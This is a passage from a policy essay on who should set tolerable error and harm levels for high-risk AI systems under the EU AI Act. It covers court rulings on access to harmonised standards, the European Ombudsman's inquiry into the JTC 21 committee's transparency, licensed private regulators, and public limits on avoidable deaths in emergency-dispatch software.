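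This reply is convincing for physical safety, where almost everyone agrees on what an injury is and wants fewer of them, but less so for exam marking or asylum claims. Consensus also tends to favour procedures over numbers. Any limit on missed emergencies would exclude some company's product and give that company a reason to keep objecting, while companies lose little by having to write down their own limits. This may be partly why the draft contains no figure.

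Trade unions and consumer groups mostly want lawmakers to settle such questions before they reach a standards committee. In a 2022 resolution, ETUC called for a separate EU directive on algorithmic systems at work. In its position paper *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for product laws substantive enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. It also wants the Commission's internal quality-control board to check each proposed product law for hidden delegation of lawmaking. That check would probably have sent the AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level of accuracy back for redrafting.

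### Two judgments on standards as law

The EU's Court of Justice has considered twice in recent years whether private bodies can write something with legal force. In the first case, the builder James Elliott Construction had put crushed rock under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which can swell, and the building cracked. The contract required rock that met the Irish version of a harmonised standard. Because a private organisation had written the harmonised standard, the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it.

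In October 2016 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that it could interpret harmonised standards. It reasoned that a harmonised standard is part of EU law because following it has a legal effect: products that meet the standard are presumed to comply with the law (the "presumption of conformity"). It also noted that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work on a standard and decides whether to publish the reference to it. The ruling was of limited help to the builder in the case, because the Court added that the standard didn't bind the Irish courts in a dispute over a private contract.

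If standards are law, people should be able to read them without paying. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel from coated products. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, chiefly their copyright. In March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal, holding that free access to the law was an overriding public interest.

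For AI, both judgments apply only once a standard appears in the Official Journal. They should now cover EN 18286, the quality management standard, but not the drafts on accuracy or risk. The Court didn't rule on minutes or lists of participants, so people can read a standard once it has legal effect but can't find out who argued for it.

The judgments leave a larger gap on the required level. If a standard set a ceiling on missed emergencies, anyone could demand to see it. But the risk management draft leaves the ceiling to the provider, so the figure goes into the provider's own files. Authorities can inspect those files, and customers learn the accuracy the provider declares, but neither judgment gives callers a right to see the ceiling.

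### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that minutes and lists of participants exist but go only to members of the standards bodies. On 16 July 2025 the group tried to build on the judgments by complaining to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions. The group argued that the Commission should apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, which would mean publishing members' affiliations, declaring conflicts of interest and balancing the interests represented.

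The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she described the committee's task as involving "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission had told the Observatory that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the Court's case law and asked 13 questions.

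In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and review the finished standards. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But the Commission said it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard is procedurally sound and complies with the law.

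The Commission also rejected the rules for expert groups because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. It argued that minutes and other working papers are not part of EU law and that publishing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. CEN-CENELEC added that it had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, for instance through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. ETUC, which edits the newsletter, tells readers that the ongoing projects remain confidential.

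The argument about conflicts of interest is sound, but it is only an argument against excluding companies. A committee can publish its members' employers without excluding anyone.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wasn't fully satisfied either. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she welcomed the Commission's explanations but asked for a meeting about what legal means it has to make the standards bodies more open.

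In her decision of 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, its review of the standards was meaningful, and it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman announced the outcome two days later as a request for more transparency.

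Both sides could find some support in the Ombudsman's decision. The Commission had done its job under the current rules, but the Ombudsman can't force it to follow her suggestions, and she wasn't ruling on whether a private committee should decide how much risk is tolerable.

Nothing in the Commission's reply suggests that it couldn't put a limit on avoidable deaths in the request it sends to the committee. It says it can't interfere in technical content, but such a limit isn't technical content. The Commission might even have grounds to send back a standard without any figures, because under its checklist for reviewing them, standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should contain reproducible tests. The committee could answer that the risk management draft at least requires objective criteria.

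### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose a different way to use private expertise. Governments would decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to make sure that they do. Every company covered would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete for customers, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

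A notified body checks a product against requirements that someone else wrote, while a licensed regulator would write its own. A licensed regulator that specialised in emergency dispatch could keep a secret library of labelled calls, test every program on it, and improve its methods each year without waiting for a committee. It could also pay engineers far more than most public authorities can, which would help with the shortage of expertise.

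If companies can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess mortgage securities and could switch agencies. Many securities with top ratings later collapsed. To prevent a similar problem, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the required outcome, so that regulators can compete only on how cheaply and conveniently they achieve it.

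That answer depends on whether the government can see the outcome in time. If one regulator's methods approved programs with twice the permitted p, a joint count across twenty ambulance services would probably reveal the problem within three months. With only one client, it could stay hidden for years. In recruitment software, it might never be discovered, because rejected applicants seldom learn whether they were the better candidates.

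The scheme would also need new legislation, since the AI Act has no such category of regulator. Somebody in government would still have to answer the hardest question, which is what accident rate to tolerate.

### Public limits and expert methods

That division of work doesn't require a market. Public authorities could decide how much harm is tolerable in each sector, and standards committees could write the methods for measuring it. For emergency dispatch, a health authority might allow at most one avoidable death per 10,000 life-threatening calls, which is the ambulance company's present limit expressed in a different unit. It might also require that no group of callers do worse than with the dispatchers alone. JTC 21 or a more specialised committee would then decide how to sample and label the calls. The provider would run the test, and an ambulance service or authority would run a smaller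 one on calls the provider had never seen.

This would answer the main objection to standards committees while keeping the committees' expertise. It would also help providers in one way, because a company that had met a public limit could defend itself much better after a death than one that had chosen its own limit.

The easiest legal route is a new standardisation request, which the Commission will probably have to write anyway when the current one expires. The Commission could use it to specify tolerable levels of harm for a few uses, and refuse to cite a standard that omitted them. Member states vote on such requests, which adds some accountability. But standards would still be voluntary, and a company could argue that the Commission had read into the Act a number that lawmakers left out.

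Common specifications would put more pressure on providers, but the Commission would first have to show that the conditions for adopting them are met. It could avoid this step if lawmakers amended the Act to give it, or a sector agency, explicit power to set limits.

A delegated power to set the required level would have to respect the EU treaties, which reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislators. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled a Council decision on patrols at sea because it gave border guards powers that could seriously interfere with fundamental rights, and only the legislators could make that kind of political decision. The Court might let them delegate a limit on missed emergency calls, but very likely not a tolerable rate of wrongly rejected asylum claims. The legislators could reduce the risk of annulment by writing the principle into the Act and delegating only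 the figures. The principle could be, for instance, that a system must not leave any group worse off than the service it replaces.

A national government could act sooner, but with less reach. The AI Act harmonises the requirements for high-risk systems, so a national law that banned the sale of any program with a p above 0.001 could conflict with it. A purchasing condition for public ambulance services would be less likely to conflict, because member states are responsible for organising their own health services. The Act expressly allows stricter national protection for workers where employers use these tools on them.

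The Commission's proposal of 6 October 2026 for a new law on standardisation would mainly help with the measurement methods. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines and let other standards organisations contribute where needs are urgent or highly specialised. It would also strengthen the duty to involve civil society and small firms, add transparency requirements, and cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. OpenForum Europe, an industry group that promotes open-source software, welcomed the plan in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). Four years is still long for AI. At that pace, a standard begun in May 2023, when the Commission made its first request, would arrive in May 2027, seven months before the rules for Annex III systems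 apply. Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on the proposal.

### Where the division breaks down

Methods of measurement can change how much harm a public limit allows. Suppose the health authority permits one avoidable death per 10,000 life-threatening calls. If the experts estimate that one wrong downgrade in twenty leads to an avoidable death, instead of one in ten, the permitted rate of wrong downgrades, p, doubles and the test shrinks from 2,995 calls to 1,497. They could also lower the confidence level from 95% to 90%, which would shrink the original test to 2,302 calls. A program exactly at the limit would then pass one time in ten instead of one in twenty.

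After hearing from experts, the authority should therefore decide the headline figure, what counts as a failure, which groups need their own results and how strong the proof must be. The experts can then work out the sampling, the labelling and the corrections for related cases. The estimate that links failures to deaths is a factual matter, but so much depends on it that the experts should publish it with the evidence and the range of disagreement.

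Public authorities aren't always independent either. Annex III includes software that helps the police assess evidence and officials examine asylum claims. The ministry that would set the tolerable error rate for these systems may belong to the government that wants to use them, and the people affected by the errors often can't vote. Parliament, or an authority independent of the government, such as a data protection supervisor, would be a better choice. For discrimination, a public body could decide only how large a measured difference between groups must be before the provider has to explain it.

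Politicians may also refuse to set a numerical limit. A minister who approves a limit of one avoidable death per 10,000 life-threatening calls can expect the press to quote it after the next death. Politicians may therefore be tempted to require zero deaths, which no test can prove, or to return to words like "appropriate". Emergency dispatch is one of the more promising places to start, because the health authorities that set response times have accepted similar criticism for years.

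Laux and colleagues propose a sensible fallback for cases where no authority will set the required level. Standards would prescribe minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, and leave the ethical choices to people closer to the system's use. The ambulance company would have to publish its limit of 0.5 deaths a year, the estimate behind it and its results for each group of callers. The region that pays for the ambulances could then compare two products and reject both. Job applicants have no buyer to do this for them, but equality bodies and trade unions could at least see what the employer's supplier had considered acceptable, and challenge it.
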